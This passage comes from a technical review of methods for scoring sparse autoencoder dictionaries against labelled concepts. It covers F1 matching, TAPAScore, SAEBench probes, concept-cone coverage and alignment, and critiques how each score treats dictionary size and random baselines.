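OR is also the wrong operation for some kinds of splitting. Klotz and colleagues motivate groups with a "striped belly" concept that an SAE has divided into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. A group that joins these latents by OR fires on every striped bird and every visible belly. The procedure would need to join them by AND to pick out striped bellies, but it cannot. Likewise, if the label in the toy example is "red square", the composite dictionary scores 1 and the simple one scores at most 0.67. Many CUB attributes pair a part of the bird with a colour or pattern, so the score may favour SAEs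 with composite latents over those with separate latents for colours and parts. Consistent with this, in one of the paper's examples, the group matched to "orange upperparts" fired most strongly on four birds with orange plumage, but three of them lacked the label because the orange was on their underparts.

Treating latents as on or off discards the strength of their activations. Klotz and colleagues chose to do this because they consider a latent poorly separated if it signals different concepts at different strengths. They also tried an established matching method that uses activation strengths. On COCO it was competitive with FBMP for small and medium dictionaries, but on CUB its scores were close to zero after correction for dictionary size.

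### Correcting for luck

Larger dictionaries can gain a lot from lucky matches. Suppose two images out of 100 show a concept, and each latent fires on two images chosen at random. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so a given latent has a 1 in 4,950 chance of matching the concept perfectly. The chance that at least one latent does is under 3% in a dictionary of 128 latents and about 56% in a dictionary of 4,096. FBMP uses the same labels to select latents and to score them, so these lucky matches count in full.

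Klotz and colleagues measured the effect with SAEs whose weights they had left at random values. The matching scores rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both CUB and COCO and for both of the networks they studied. Raw scores therefore don't compare dictionary sizes fairly, as premise 3 requires. To correct for this, they subtract an untrained baseline:

$$\Delta\text{Match} = \text{Match}_{\text{trained}} - \text{Match}_{\text{untrained}}.$$

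The untrained SAE goes through the same matching procedure as the trained one, so subtracting its score also accounts for the extra chance matches that come from picking groups. This comparison is stricter than coin flips because an untrained latent is a random weighted sum of the network's activations, which already carry information about the concepts.

However, the correction can penalize larger SAEs too much. For example, one SAE might match half of the concepts perfectly and do no better than an untrained SAE on the rest. A larger SAE might match the same half but have a higher untrained baseline.

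| | Smaller SAE | Larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Raw matching score | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Score minus baseline | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Score minus baseline, divided by 1 minus baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two SAEs have learned equally much. The raw score is 0.10 higher for the larger one, and the corrected score is 0.10 higher for the smaller one, because the correction subtracts the baseline, the score expected from luck, even from concepts with perfect matches. Dividing the corrected score by the difference between the maximum score and the baseline, as in the last row, would fix this case. Matches in real SAEs won't divide so neatly into perfect and lucky ones, but a fall in the corrected score at large sizes is weaker evidence against large dictionaries if the raw score is still rising.

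### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match a concept's labels well without responding to the concept. Klotz and colleagues looked at the latent that best matched "sports ball" in a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents. The four images that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and one had neither a visible ball nor the "sports ball" label. The latent had apparently learned something closer to "tennis".

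One way to check is to change the concept and leave everything else in the image alone. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For example, an edit might change a bird's breast from solid to spotted, which adds "spotted" and removes "solid". The test takes the latents that FBMP (or one-to-one matching) has already matched to each of these attributes. A group counts as 1 if any of its latents is on and 0 if none is. For each pair,

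$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \text{state after} - \text{state before}$$

for the group matched to the added attribute, and $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same difference for the group matched to the removed one. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose that in 100 such edits the "spotted" group switches on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" group switches on 10 times and off 40 times. Then $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30, and the TAPAScore is 0.85. A group that always fires or responds only to the background would score 0. The highest possible score is 2, or 1 if the edits only remove things, so scores from the two kinds of dataset are not on the same scale.

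No suitable collection of realistic image pairs existed, so Klotz and colleagues made two collections with Flux2, an image generator that can edit photographs. For synCUB, they gave it a bird photograph and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, with instructions to change only that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background. For synCOCO, they used it to remove every object of one kind from an everyday scene. They did not add objects, because the results would often have been implausible, such as a car where a table had been.

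| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Change one attribute of a bird | Remove one kind of object |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects covered | 43 | 79 |

A classifier flagged doubtful edits, and four of the researchers reviewed them by hand. For synCOCO they also checked every unflagged pair and rejected 36%, mostly because part of the object was still there. They did not review all the unflagged synCUB pairs. They later checked a sample of 150 without knowing which pairs the classifier had flagged and rejected about 11%, so roughly one in ten of the unflagged synCUB pairs may be faulty. Faulty edits should mostly pull the TAPAScore towards zero for every SAE rather than favour one setting.

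High scores could also come from latents that switch whenever an image changes at all. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues measured how often the groups matched to untouched attributes switched in either direction. The rate was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB, which they describe as low. Random switching would largely cancel out in the TAPAScore, because switching off and switching on have opposite signs. But on synCUB, changing one attribute of a bird also switched about a fifth of the groups matched to other attributes, so the matched latents are not very selective. Some of this switching may be due to unintended changes by the image generator.

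### Trained SAEs against untrained ones

The study used two vision networks: CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without captions. For each photograph, Klotz and colleagues took one activation vector from the final layer. They trained four SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU) on these vectors, separately for CUB and COCO, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. For all designs except JumpReLU, they set K to 32 because CUB images have an average of 32 labelled attributes. A separate test of other values supported a moderate K.

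They then checked whether each score could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. This is a minimal requirement, since a score that rates random weights as highly as trained ones can't help anyone choose a dictionary size. They used raw matching scores, because the corrected score of an untrained SAE is zero by definition. For comparison, they included three scores from earlier work:

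- The MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) trains a predictor that relates latents to labelled attributes.
- CKNNA measures whether images that are close together in the network's activations are also close together in the SAE's latents.

The results for CLIP were as follows.

| Score | Trained compared with untrained, CUB | Trained compared with untrained, COCO |
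|---|---|---|
| Matching score, single latents and groups | Clearly higher | Clearly higher |
| TAPAScore | Clearly higher; untrained near zero | Clearly higher; untrained near zero |
| FMS | Little difference | Higher |
| MS | Little difference | Little difference |
| CKNNA | Lower | Lower |

The result for CKNNA makes sense, because a random projection can preserve distances between images without separating any concepts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MS and FMS, which describe individual latents. Klotz and colleagues averaged them over the whole SAE, and acknowledge that the scores were not designed for this.

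Passing this check shows that the matching score and TAPAScore measure something that training produces. It is much weaker evidence that they can rank two trained SAEs with similar settings, because the scores for trained SAEs were pooled over all designs and sizes. Across the trained SAEs, the two scores rose and fell together on the bird images, but not on COCO. There, the correlation was close to zero for FBMP and negative for one-to-one matching, because the matching score kept rising with dictionary size after TAPAScore had begun to fall.

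Klotz and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each attribute and scored its yes-or-no predictions the same way as the latents. On CUB, all four SAE designs scored well below the probes at every dictionary size. The chess model showed a similar gap. On CUB, part of the gap may be due to the matching rule, because a probe for "orange upperparts" can learn the combination of colour and place directly, but FBMP can't combine an "orange" latent with an "upperparts" latent.

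### Scores that use probes

Language model researchers more often train small classifiers on the latents or measure how removing some latents affects a classifier. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight evaluations for SAEs on language models. Four of them measure how well a few latents isolate a labelled concept.

**k-sparse probing.** For a concept such as "this text is in French", the procedure averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text and finds the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept. It then trains a linear classifier on those latents alone and reports its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench uses 35 such tasks, on topics such as professions, product reviews and programming languages, with $k$ equal to 1, 2 or 5. Unlike F1 matching, this score uses activation strengths. A latent that fires weakly on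 many other texts can still do well, because the classifier learns its own threshold. Accuracy should be compared with a baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared a trained SAE with a random one with about the same L0. With five latents, accuracy was 0.858 for the trained SAE and 0.744 for the random one.

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** This score tests whether deleting a few latents can remove an unwanted concept from a classifier. The procedure trains a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can rely on gender as well as profession. It then looks for the latents that matter most to a separate gender probe. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, rank latent $a$ by

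$$I_a = (d_a \cdot p)\,(\bar{z}_a^{+} - \bar{z}_a^{-}),$$

where $d_a$ is the latent's direction, $p$ is the probe's weight vector, and the last two terms are the latent's average activations on texts with and without the concept. A latent ranks highly if its direction affects the probe and it fires differently on the two groups of texts. The procedure sets the top-ranked latents to zero and tests the profession classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

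$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession without the bias. If deletion raises the accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and the best possible is 0.90, the score is 0.5. In an optional extra step, a language model judges which latents are really about the unwanted concept. Scores with and without that step correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench leaves it out.

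**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** works with any set of classes, such as five professions, whereas SCR needs two concepts that can be made to overlap in the training texts. The researcher trains one probe per class, deletes the latents most important to one probe, and measures how much each probe's accuracy falls. The score is the fall for the intended class minus the average fall for the others, averaged over the classes. If deleting the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.03 on average, the result for dentists is 0.17. (The formula printed in *SAEBench* has the opposite sign, which would give good SAEs negative scores.) Both scores depend on how many latents the researcher deletes. Karvonen and colleagues report results for between 5 and 500, and concentrate on 20 because a person could still inspect that many. Chanin advises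 against both scores, partly because they are noisy.

**RAVEL.** RAVEL measures changes in the language model's own predictions, while SCR and TPP measure changes in probes. It tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others, for example making the model answer that Paris is in Japan but still that people there speak French. The procedure encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies some of the latent values from Tokyo to Paris, and decodes the result back into the model. A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects which latents to copy. The score is the average of two rates: how often the intended fact changes, and how often the other facts stay the same. A good score therefore shows that some set of latents can separate the two facts, but that set need not be small or easy to find without labels. SAEBench also reports a score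 of 0.87 for a reference method that learns its own directions instead of using the SAE's.

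## Scores that compare latent directions with supervised concept directions

Matching scores compare labels with the inputs on which latents fire. Each latent and each concept in a CBM also has a direction in activation space, and Rocchi and colleagues compare these two sets of directions. They published their framework in December 2025 and revised it in 2026, with new experiments and somewhat different figures.

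### Concept cones

Because latent activations are never negative, an SAE can add latent directions but not subtract them. The concept cone of a dictionary is the set of all vectors that such sums can produce:

$$C_D = \Big\{ \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j d_j \;:\; \alpha_j \ge 0 \Big\},$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. In two dimensions, a latent pointing right and another pointing up generate the upper right quarter of the plane. No nonnegative sum of them points left. A real SAE reaches less than its whole cone, because only a few latents can be active at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) accordingly describes SAE reconstructions as lying in a sparse nonnegative span.

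Rocchi and colleagues hypothesize that a good SAE's cone contains the CBM's directions, or comes close to them, and that each CBM direction needs only a few latents.

### Rebuilding a concept direction

To test this, they take each CBM direction $v_i$ and look for the best sparse, nonnegative sum of latent directions:

$$\alpha_i^* = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \Big\lVert v_i - \sum_j \alpha_j d_j \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_j .$$

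This $\lambda$ is separate from the one used to train the SAE. It makes the fit prefer small total weights, which usually means fewer latents. If $\hat{v}_i$ is the rebuilt direction, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat{v}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert_2^2}.$$

Suppose an SAE has perpendicular latents for "red" and "square", and the CBM has a "red square" direction of length one, halfway between them. With $\lambda = 0$, the fit uses 0.71 of each latent and coverage is 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it uses 0.61 of each and coverage is 0.74. If the SAE also has a "red square" latent, the best fit uses 0.9 of that latent alone, and coverage is 0.81. So the penalty lowers coverage even for a perfect match, and its size determines how much the score favours one latent over two.

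Rocchi and colleagues do not report the $\lambda$ they used. They define a count of the latents in each fit but do not report that either, so we can't tell whether the CBM's concepts need only a few latents. Coverage also gives more weight to longer concept directions, and a direction three times as long as another counts nine times as much.

A more basic difficulty is that the two methods use their directions differently. An SAE's decoder adds up latent directions to rebuild the input activations, whereas a CBM multiplies activations by concept directions to get concept scores. Rocchi and colleagues' proof that both methods produce cones describes the CBM's classifier as receiving a weighted sum of concept directions, but in the equations that define their CBMs, the classifier receives only the scores.

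The distinction matters when features overlap. Suppose the network writes "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0.6, 0.8). A classifier that detects red without being affected by squares needs a direction perpendicular to "square", such as (0.8, −0.6). If an SAE has learned both features exactly, its best nonnegative fit to the classifier's direction is 0.8 of "red" and none of "square", so its coverage is only 0.64 even with no penalty. Adding a useless latent at (0, −1), a direction in which the network writes nothing, would raise coverage to 1.

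### Alignment and prediction

Three other scores compare latents and concepts more directly. Geometric alignment finds the concept direction most similar to each latent's direction and averages these similarities over all $n$ latents:

$$\rho_{\text{geom}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, \lvert \text{corr}(d_j, v_i) \rvert .$$

This score can be low when coverage is high. In the first example above, the "red" and "square" latents can rebuild the "red square" direction completely, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with it. The formula also takes absolute values, so a latent pointing directly away from a concept counts as a perfect match, although no positive multiple of it can help rebuild the concept.

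Activation alignment does the same with behaviour on images. If $z_j$ lists latent $j$'s activations on all the images and $c_i$ lists the CBM's scores for concept $i$,

$$\rho_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i\, \lvert \text{corr}(z_j, c_i) \rvert .$$

Two models can share a direction but respond differently to images because their encoders and thresholds differ. Activation alignment can detect this difference, but it does not show whether a few latent directions can reconstruct the concept. It also uses the CBM's scores rather than the original labels, so an SAE can score lower for disagreeing with the CBM even when the CBM is wrong.

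The third score measures how well a linear regression on all the latents predicts the CBM's scores. If $\tilde{c}_i$ is the prediction for concept $i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ its average,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert c_i - \tilde{c}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert c_i - \bar{c}_i \rVert_2^2}.$$

The regression can use every latent and give some negative weights, so a high $R^2$ doesn't mean that any latent corresponds to a concept. Rocchi and colleagues prove this with a construction in which each latent is a weighted sum of all the concepts, with slightly more weight on one. With 100 independent concepts, each present half the time, and weights of 1.1 on that concept and 1 on the others, $R^2$ is 1 but each latent's highest correlation with any concept is 0.11.

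They also compute an F1 score for each image. They assign every latent to the concept it correlates with most, then check whether the concepts of the most active latents match the CBM's highest-scoring concepts.

### Trained and untrained SAEs

Rocchi and colleagues used three vision networks, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2. The final activations have 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50 and 768 in the other two. They trained SAEs and CBMs on the CUB bird photographs and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. By default, the SAEs had an expansion factor of 2 and about 0.5% of their latents active, which is about 20 of 4,096 for ResNet-50 and 8 of 1,536 for the other two.

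The CUB labels cover 168 of the 312 attributes and are the same for every bird of a species, based on a majority vote. A latent that fires on red wings only when they are visible may therefore disagree with the labels. For ImageNet, a vision-language model annotated the 3,545 concepts, so those labels are not really human. The CBMs classified images reasonably well, with accuracies of 70% to 84% on CUB and 78% to 80% on ImageNet.

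The first version of the paper compares a trained TopK SAE with an untrained one for each network and dataset. Each cell below gives the trained score first.

| Network, dataset | Coverage | Geometric alignment | Activation alignment | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.241 / 0.662 | 0.099 / 0.063 | 0.062 / 0.052 | 0.968 / 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.193 / 0.869 | 0.156 / 0.068 | 0.086 / 0.052 | 0.881 / 0.729 |
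| ViT, CUB | 0.261 / 0.666 | 0.208 / 0.103 | 0.066 / 0.075 | 0.736 / 0.638 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.012 / 0.908 | 0.116 / 0.070 | 0.145 / 0.047 | 0.491 / 0.173 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.275 / 0.736 | 0.331 / 0.102 | 0.076 / 0.096 | 0.847 / 0.795 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.028 / 0.745 | 0.114 / 0.078 | 0.119 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.268 |

Coverage ranks the untrained SAE higher in all six comparisons. CKNNA failed in the same way when Klotz and colleagues tested it. Geometric alignment and $R^2$ rank the trained SAE higher in all six, activation alignment in four, and the F1 score in three. The revised version shows the same contrast between coverage and $R^2$. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, coverage was 0.17 for the trained SAE and 0.87 for the untrained one, while $R^2$ was 0.71 and 0.32, respectively.

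Even the scores that improve with training sometimes improve very little. The revised version also has a combined alignment score, which for ViT on CUB was 0.0922 with training and 0.0919 without. That difference is negligible, because geometric alignment varied by about 0.01 between random starts in a related experiment with the same network and dataset.

Chance explains much of geometric alignment. The best absolute correlation between a random direction and 168 other random directions averages about 0.064 in 2,048 dimensions and about 0.105 in 768. The untrained SAEs on CUB scored almost exactly these values, at 0.063, 0.103 and 0.102. The trained ResNet-50 SAE scored 0.099, so its typical latent was only slightly closer to a labelled concept than a random direction would be. Most of its latents may represent things that aren't among the labelled concepts, so the low score is not necessarily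 a fault.

The coverage results fit the hypothesis less well. On CUB, the trained cones reconstructed only about a quarter of the concept directions' squared length, and for ViT and DINOv2 on ImageNet they reconstructed between 1% and 3%. A smaller $\lambda$ would have raised these figures, but as reported they don't show that the SAE's cone contains the CBM's directions.

Rocchi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their scores, taken together, distinguish learned structure from random structure, and they present this as evidence against claims that untrained SAEs produce interpretable latents. Yet SAEs with random parts can do surprisingly well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze some components at or near their random starting values, trained the rest, and had a language model describe the latents and test the descriptions. Shi and colleagues give average scores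 of 0.87 for these controls and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The two findings are compatible, since Rocchi and colleagues' control had no trained parts, and a latent can be easy to describe without resembling anything on a fixed list.

### Why a random cone covers more

Nonnegative sums of a set of directions fill the entire space unless all the directions lie on one side of some flat boundary through the origin. When there are exactly twice as many random directions as dimensions, the chance that their sums fill the space is one half. In a space of 768 or 2,048 dimensions, it becomes almost certain with slightly more directions than that. An untrained dictionary with an expansion factor of 4 would therefore have a coverage of 1 for any list of concepts if the fit had no sparsity penalty. That score would be meaningless, because the fit might need as many latents as there are dimensions.

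Training pulls latents towards the directions that the network's activations use. Fewer latents then point in other directions, so fewer can help rebuild a CBM direction that points partly in those other directions, like the one for "red" in the example with overlapping features.

Rocchi and colleagues give a similar explanation, that trained latents are more compact and so span a smaller region. Their first evidence is the median distance between pairs of latent directions, which was 1.4142 for a random SAE, 1.3900 after training on CUB and 1.4051 after training on ImageNet. For directions of length one, a distance of 1.4142 means they are perpendicular, and 1.3900 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. The difference is small, so this measurement alone is weak evidence for a much smaller cone.

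They also tested the cones directly by measuring how much of each dictionary the other could rebuild. Across the three networks and two datasets, the random cone covered 51% to 63% of the trained latents' squared length, while the trained cone covered only 10% to 45% of the random latents'. This is better evidence, but it is far from showing that the random cone contains the trained one.

We can't fix coverage by subtracting an untrained baseline, as Klotz and colleagues do with their matching score, because the result would be negative in every row of the table above. A more promising approach is to keep the SAE fixed and change the concepts. Rocchi and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 on CUB by replacing the trained CBM with a random one that had the same number of concepts. Coverage fell from 0.248 to 0.098 and $R^2$ from 0.957 to 0.707, so the trained SAE rebuilt the CBM's learned directions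 better than arbitrary ones. This comparison is fair only if both sets of directions have similar lengths, because the same $\lambda$ removes a larger share of a short direction.

### Six designs

The first version also compares six SAE designs on CUB: ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, matching pursuit (MP) and archetypal. MP picks latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error. The archetypal design requires each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. The table gives each design's coverage, with the share of latents active on an average image in brackets.

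| Design | ResNet-50 | ViT | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.350 (1.5%) | 0.152 (1.0%) | 0.676 (3.7%) |
| TopK | 0.241 (0.5%) | 0.260 (0.5%) | 0.275 (0.5%) |
| BatchTopK | 0.657 (1.2%) | 0.607 (3.1%) | 0.632 (1.8%) |
| JumpReLU | 0.419 (2.0%) | 0.362 (3.3%) | 0.706 (5.1%) |
| MP | 0.363 (1.2%) | 0.133 (0.3%) | 0.193 (0.3%) |
| Archetypal | 0.550 (0.9%) | 0.230 (2.6%) | 0.395 (0.6%) |

Rocchi and colleagues conclude that BatchTopK and archetypal SAEs consistently have better coverage and competitive geometric alignment. The figures support this for BatchTopK on ResNet-50 and ViT, but archetypal SAEs ranked only fourth on both ViT and DINOv2.

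The designs also differed in sparsity. On DINOv2, they rank in the same order by coverage as by share of active latents, from JumpReLU down to MP. Rocchi and colleagues matched sparsity only where they could, so the coverage differences on DINOv2 may be due more to sparsity than to design. BatchTopK's lead on ResNet-50 is more convincing, because JumpReLU and ReLU had more active latents there and still scored much lower.

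Geometric alignment ranks the designs differently from coverage. TopK had the worst coverage on ResNet-50 but the best geometric alignment on ViT (0.208) and DINOv2 (0.331). On ResNet-50, all six designs had geometric alignment scores between 0.098 and 0.101, so the score could not distinguish them.

The coverage ranking changed in the revised version. On ResNet-50 and CUB, ReLU, JumpReLU and MP all reached 0.82 or 0.83, compared with 0.63 for BatchTopK and 0.12 for TopK. MP's $R^2$ was only 0.51, while the other designs all scored at least 0.90. Coverage is a poor guide to which design to choose, because it places MP among the best even though MP is by far the worst at predicting the concepts.

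Rocchi and colleagues report that the ranking was stable whether the CBM was trained independently, sequentially or jointly. The independent and sequential CBMs provide nearly the same test, since both learn their concept directions from the concept labels alone. The joint CBM is a better test because it learns concepts and classes together. It gave the same coverage ranking, so the ranking seems to depend less on how the CBM was trained than on how the SAEs were trained. The ranking might still change with another list of concepts because, as Hindupur and colleagues argue, each SAE design suits concepts of certain shapes.

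### What happens to the scores as a dictionary grows

Coverage cannot fall if we add latents to an existing dictionary and keep $\lambda$ the same. Let $P_i$ be the lowest value that the fitting problem reaches for concept $i$, including the penalty. At the best fit, the rebuilt direction satisfies

$$\lVert \hat{v}_i \rVert_2^2 = \lVert v_i \rVert_2^2 - P_i .$$

Adding latents to a dictionary can't raise $P_i$ or lower coverage, even if the new latents are random, because their weights can be set to zero. In practice, researchers train each size from scratch, so a larger SAE doesn't keep the smaller one's directions and its coverage could be lower. But the formula still gives larger dictionaries an advantage unrelated to what they have learned.

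Geometric alignment has the opposite problem, because it averages over latents rather than concepts. Suppose that a list has 100 concepts, that an SAE has a perfectly aligned latent for each one, and that every other latent has a best correlation of 0.1. With 200 latents, the score is

$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.1}{200} = 0.55 .$$

With 1,000 latents, the score is (100 + 90)/1,000 = 0.19. These figures are invented, not taken from the paper, but they show how far the score can fall even when the SAE has a perfect latent for every labelled concept. The extra 800 latents might represent the unlabelled concepts that someone trained the SAE to find.

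This conflicts with Rocchi and colleagues' aim of letting an SAE find concepts beyond the CBM's list. They acknowledge in their revised appendix that such extra concepts can make alignment low even when coverage is perfect. Yet they treat falling alignment as a drawback of larger dictionaries when they recommend a moderate expansion factor. If one score tends to rise with dictionary size and the other tends to fall, balancing them can favour a middle size even when every added latent is useful.

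One remedy is to find the best latent for each concept and average over concepts, as matching scores do. In the example, this would give 1 at both sizes. The score would still need a correction for chance matches. Averaging over latents makes more sense when every true concept is known, because a latent that resembles none of them is then a real error. For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on artificial data built from 4,096 known directions, matches latents to those directions, and averages the absolute cosine similarity.

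$R^2$ can also rise with SAE size because a linear regression with at least as many independent predictors as examples can fit any values perfectly, even random ones. CUB has about 6,000 training images and slightly fewer test images. In the revised version, $R^2$ on CUB reached 1.0000 for ResNet-50 SAEs with 8,192 latents and for a DINOv2 SAE with 6,144. This suggests that the regression was fitted and scored on the same images. If so, those results provide almost no information about the concepts, and some of the high values for smaller SAEs may also be due to overfitting. Scoring the regression on new images would remove most of this problem.

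These scores also depend on the size of the concept list and the number of dimensions. Rocchi and colleagues compared a single fixed SAE with CBMs that used 10, 35 or 70 concepts to tell huskies from wolves. Geometric alignment rose from 0.050 to 0.063 to 0.076. They took this to mean that a richer vocabulary matches the SAE better, but scores for random concept directions would also rise, from about 0.04 to 0.05 to 0.06, because each latent's best match is picked from more concepts.

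The number of dimensions has a similar effect when they compare layers of ResNet-50 on CUB. Geometric alignment was highest in the first layer, at 0.199, and lowest in the last, at 0.074. They suggest that early features are more generic and have clearer directions. But the first layer has only 256 dimensions, so its expected score from chance alone is about 0.18. Someone choosing a layer by this score would tend to pick the one with the fewest dimensions, even though coverage, $R^2$ and the F1 score were all highest in the last layer.

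## What the labels say about dictionary size and expansion factor

Several studies that use labelled concepts recommend a moderate dictionary size, but they differ on what counts as moderate. In one study, some of the best-scoring SAEs have fewer latents than the activations have dimensions, while another study recommends about twice as many latents as dimensions.

### Birds and everyday scenes

The table shows how Klotz and colleagues' scores changed as they repeatedly doubled the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 latents, for SAEs trained on CLIP activations. They kept K at 32, except in JumpReLU, which has no K. All the scores are for groups of up to three latents, and the matching scores are corrected for the untrained baseline.

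| Design | Matching score, CUB | TAPAScore, CUB | Matching score, COCO | TAPAScore, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the matching score | Stable or rising | Falls after 512 to 1,024 |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score | Stable or rising | Rises to 2,048, then levels off |
| TopK | Rises to 2,048, then drops | Peaks early, then drops sharply | Rises, then levels off | Falls after 512 to 1,024 |
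| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Rises to about 2,048, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |

On the bird photographs, the dictionary size with the best matching score ranges from 256 to at least 4,096 latents, depending on the design. TopK is the most worrying case because its matching score is highest at 2,048 latents, but its TAPAScore has already fallen a long way by that size, so the matched latents respond much less reliably when an edit changes the attribute.

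As noted earlier, the two scores were positively correlated on CUB but not on COCO, so in everyday scenes a higher matching score gave no reason to expect a higher TAPAScore. On CUB, the correlation was highest for groups selected by F0.5. (Klotz and colleagues plot the correlations without printing the coefficients.)

Klotz and colleagues interpret the falling TAPAScore as a loss of interpretability, but it could also reflect lower recall. The COCO edits only remove objects, and a group of latents can switch off only if it was on before the edit, so its TAPAScore can't exceed its recall on those photographs. Suppose a small dictionary's group for "car" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.7, and a larger dictionary's group has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5. The F1 score rises from 0.58 to 0.64, while the highest possible TAPAScore falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The larger dictionary's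 latents would be more selective, but three of them would cover less of the concept. Reporting precision and recall separately at each size would help to tell these explanations apart.

CUB's small number of training images probably also affected the bird results. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the reconstruction error on test images rose as the dictionary grew, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. These are also the two designs whose matching scores peaked early, so measuring reconstruction error on new images would have revealed the problem with large dictionaries without any labels. On COCO, which has far more images, the test error kept falling as the dictionary grew.

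Larger dictionaries lowered the TAPAScore less with DINOv2 activations than with CLIP activations. On CUB, BatchTopK stayed fairly stable, and Matryoshka scored best at the largest sizes, the reverse of its result with CLIP. On COCO, scores declined mildly. The recommendation of a moderate size therefore rests mainly on the CLIP results.

A few examples show that some concepts depend little on dictionary size. For "giraffe", the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents all showed giraffes, with both 256 and 2,048 latents. For "horse", a group of latents from the smaller TopK dictionary retrieved four horses, while the larger dictionary retrieved two horses, a bench and a dog. Four images per concept are too few for a conclusion, but these common animals didn't need thousands of latents.

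### The recommendation of factor 2

Rocchi and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at expansion factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and they recommend a factor of about 2. Their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were as follows. (We can work out L0 from the share of active latents that they report.)

| Factor | Latents | L0 | Coverage | R² | Geometric alignment | Activation alignment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
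| 1 | 2,048 | 10 | 0.034 | 0.655 | 0.126 | 0.207 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 20 | 0.167 | 0.711 | 0.118 | 0.165 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 41 | 0.713 | 0.779 | 0.124 | 0.151 | 0.136 |
| 8 | 16,384 | 82 | 0.937 | 0.844 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.137 |

For all three networks and both datasets, coverage and $R^2$ were higher at factor 8 than at factor 1, and both alignment scores were lower. F1 fell on CUB and rose slightly on ImageNet. (Rocchi and colleagues describe it as falling in their main text and as rising in their appendix.)

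No score consistently peaks at factor 2. F1 did so in three of the six combinations of network and dataset, and geometric alignment in one. The recommendation is a judgement about how to weigh scores that rise as the dictionary grows against scores that fall, and some of those trends are artefacts of how the scores treat larger dictionaries.

In Rocchi and colleagues' results, coverage more than tripled between factors 2 and 8 in all six combinations. For ViT on ImageNet, it rose from 0.01 to 0.76. These figures contradict their argument that coverage levels off beyond factor 2. Someone who cared mostly about coverage would choose factor 8, and might well try 16.

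It is also unclear how much of this is due to size. Rocchi and colleagues kept about 0.5% of latents active at every factor, so an SAE at factor 8 used eight times as many latents per image as one at factor 1. Their sparsity experiment, which used SAEs at factor 4, helps to separate the two changes because its sparsest SAEs had about the same L0 as the SAEs at factor 1 (10 for ResNet-50 and 4 for the other networks). The table compares coverage.

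| Network, dataset | Factor 1 | Factor 4, same L0 | Factor 4, four times the L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.608 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.713 |
| ViT, CUB | 0.079 | 0.131 | 0.438 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.381 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.048 |

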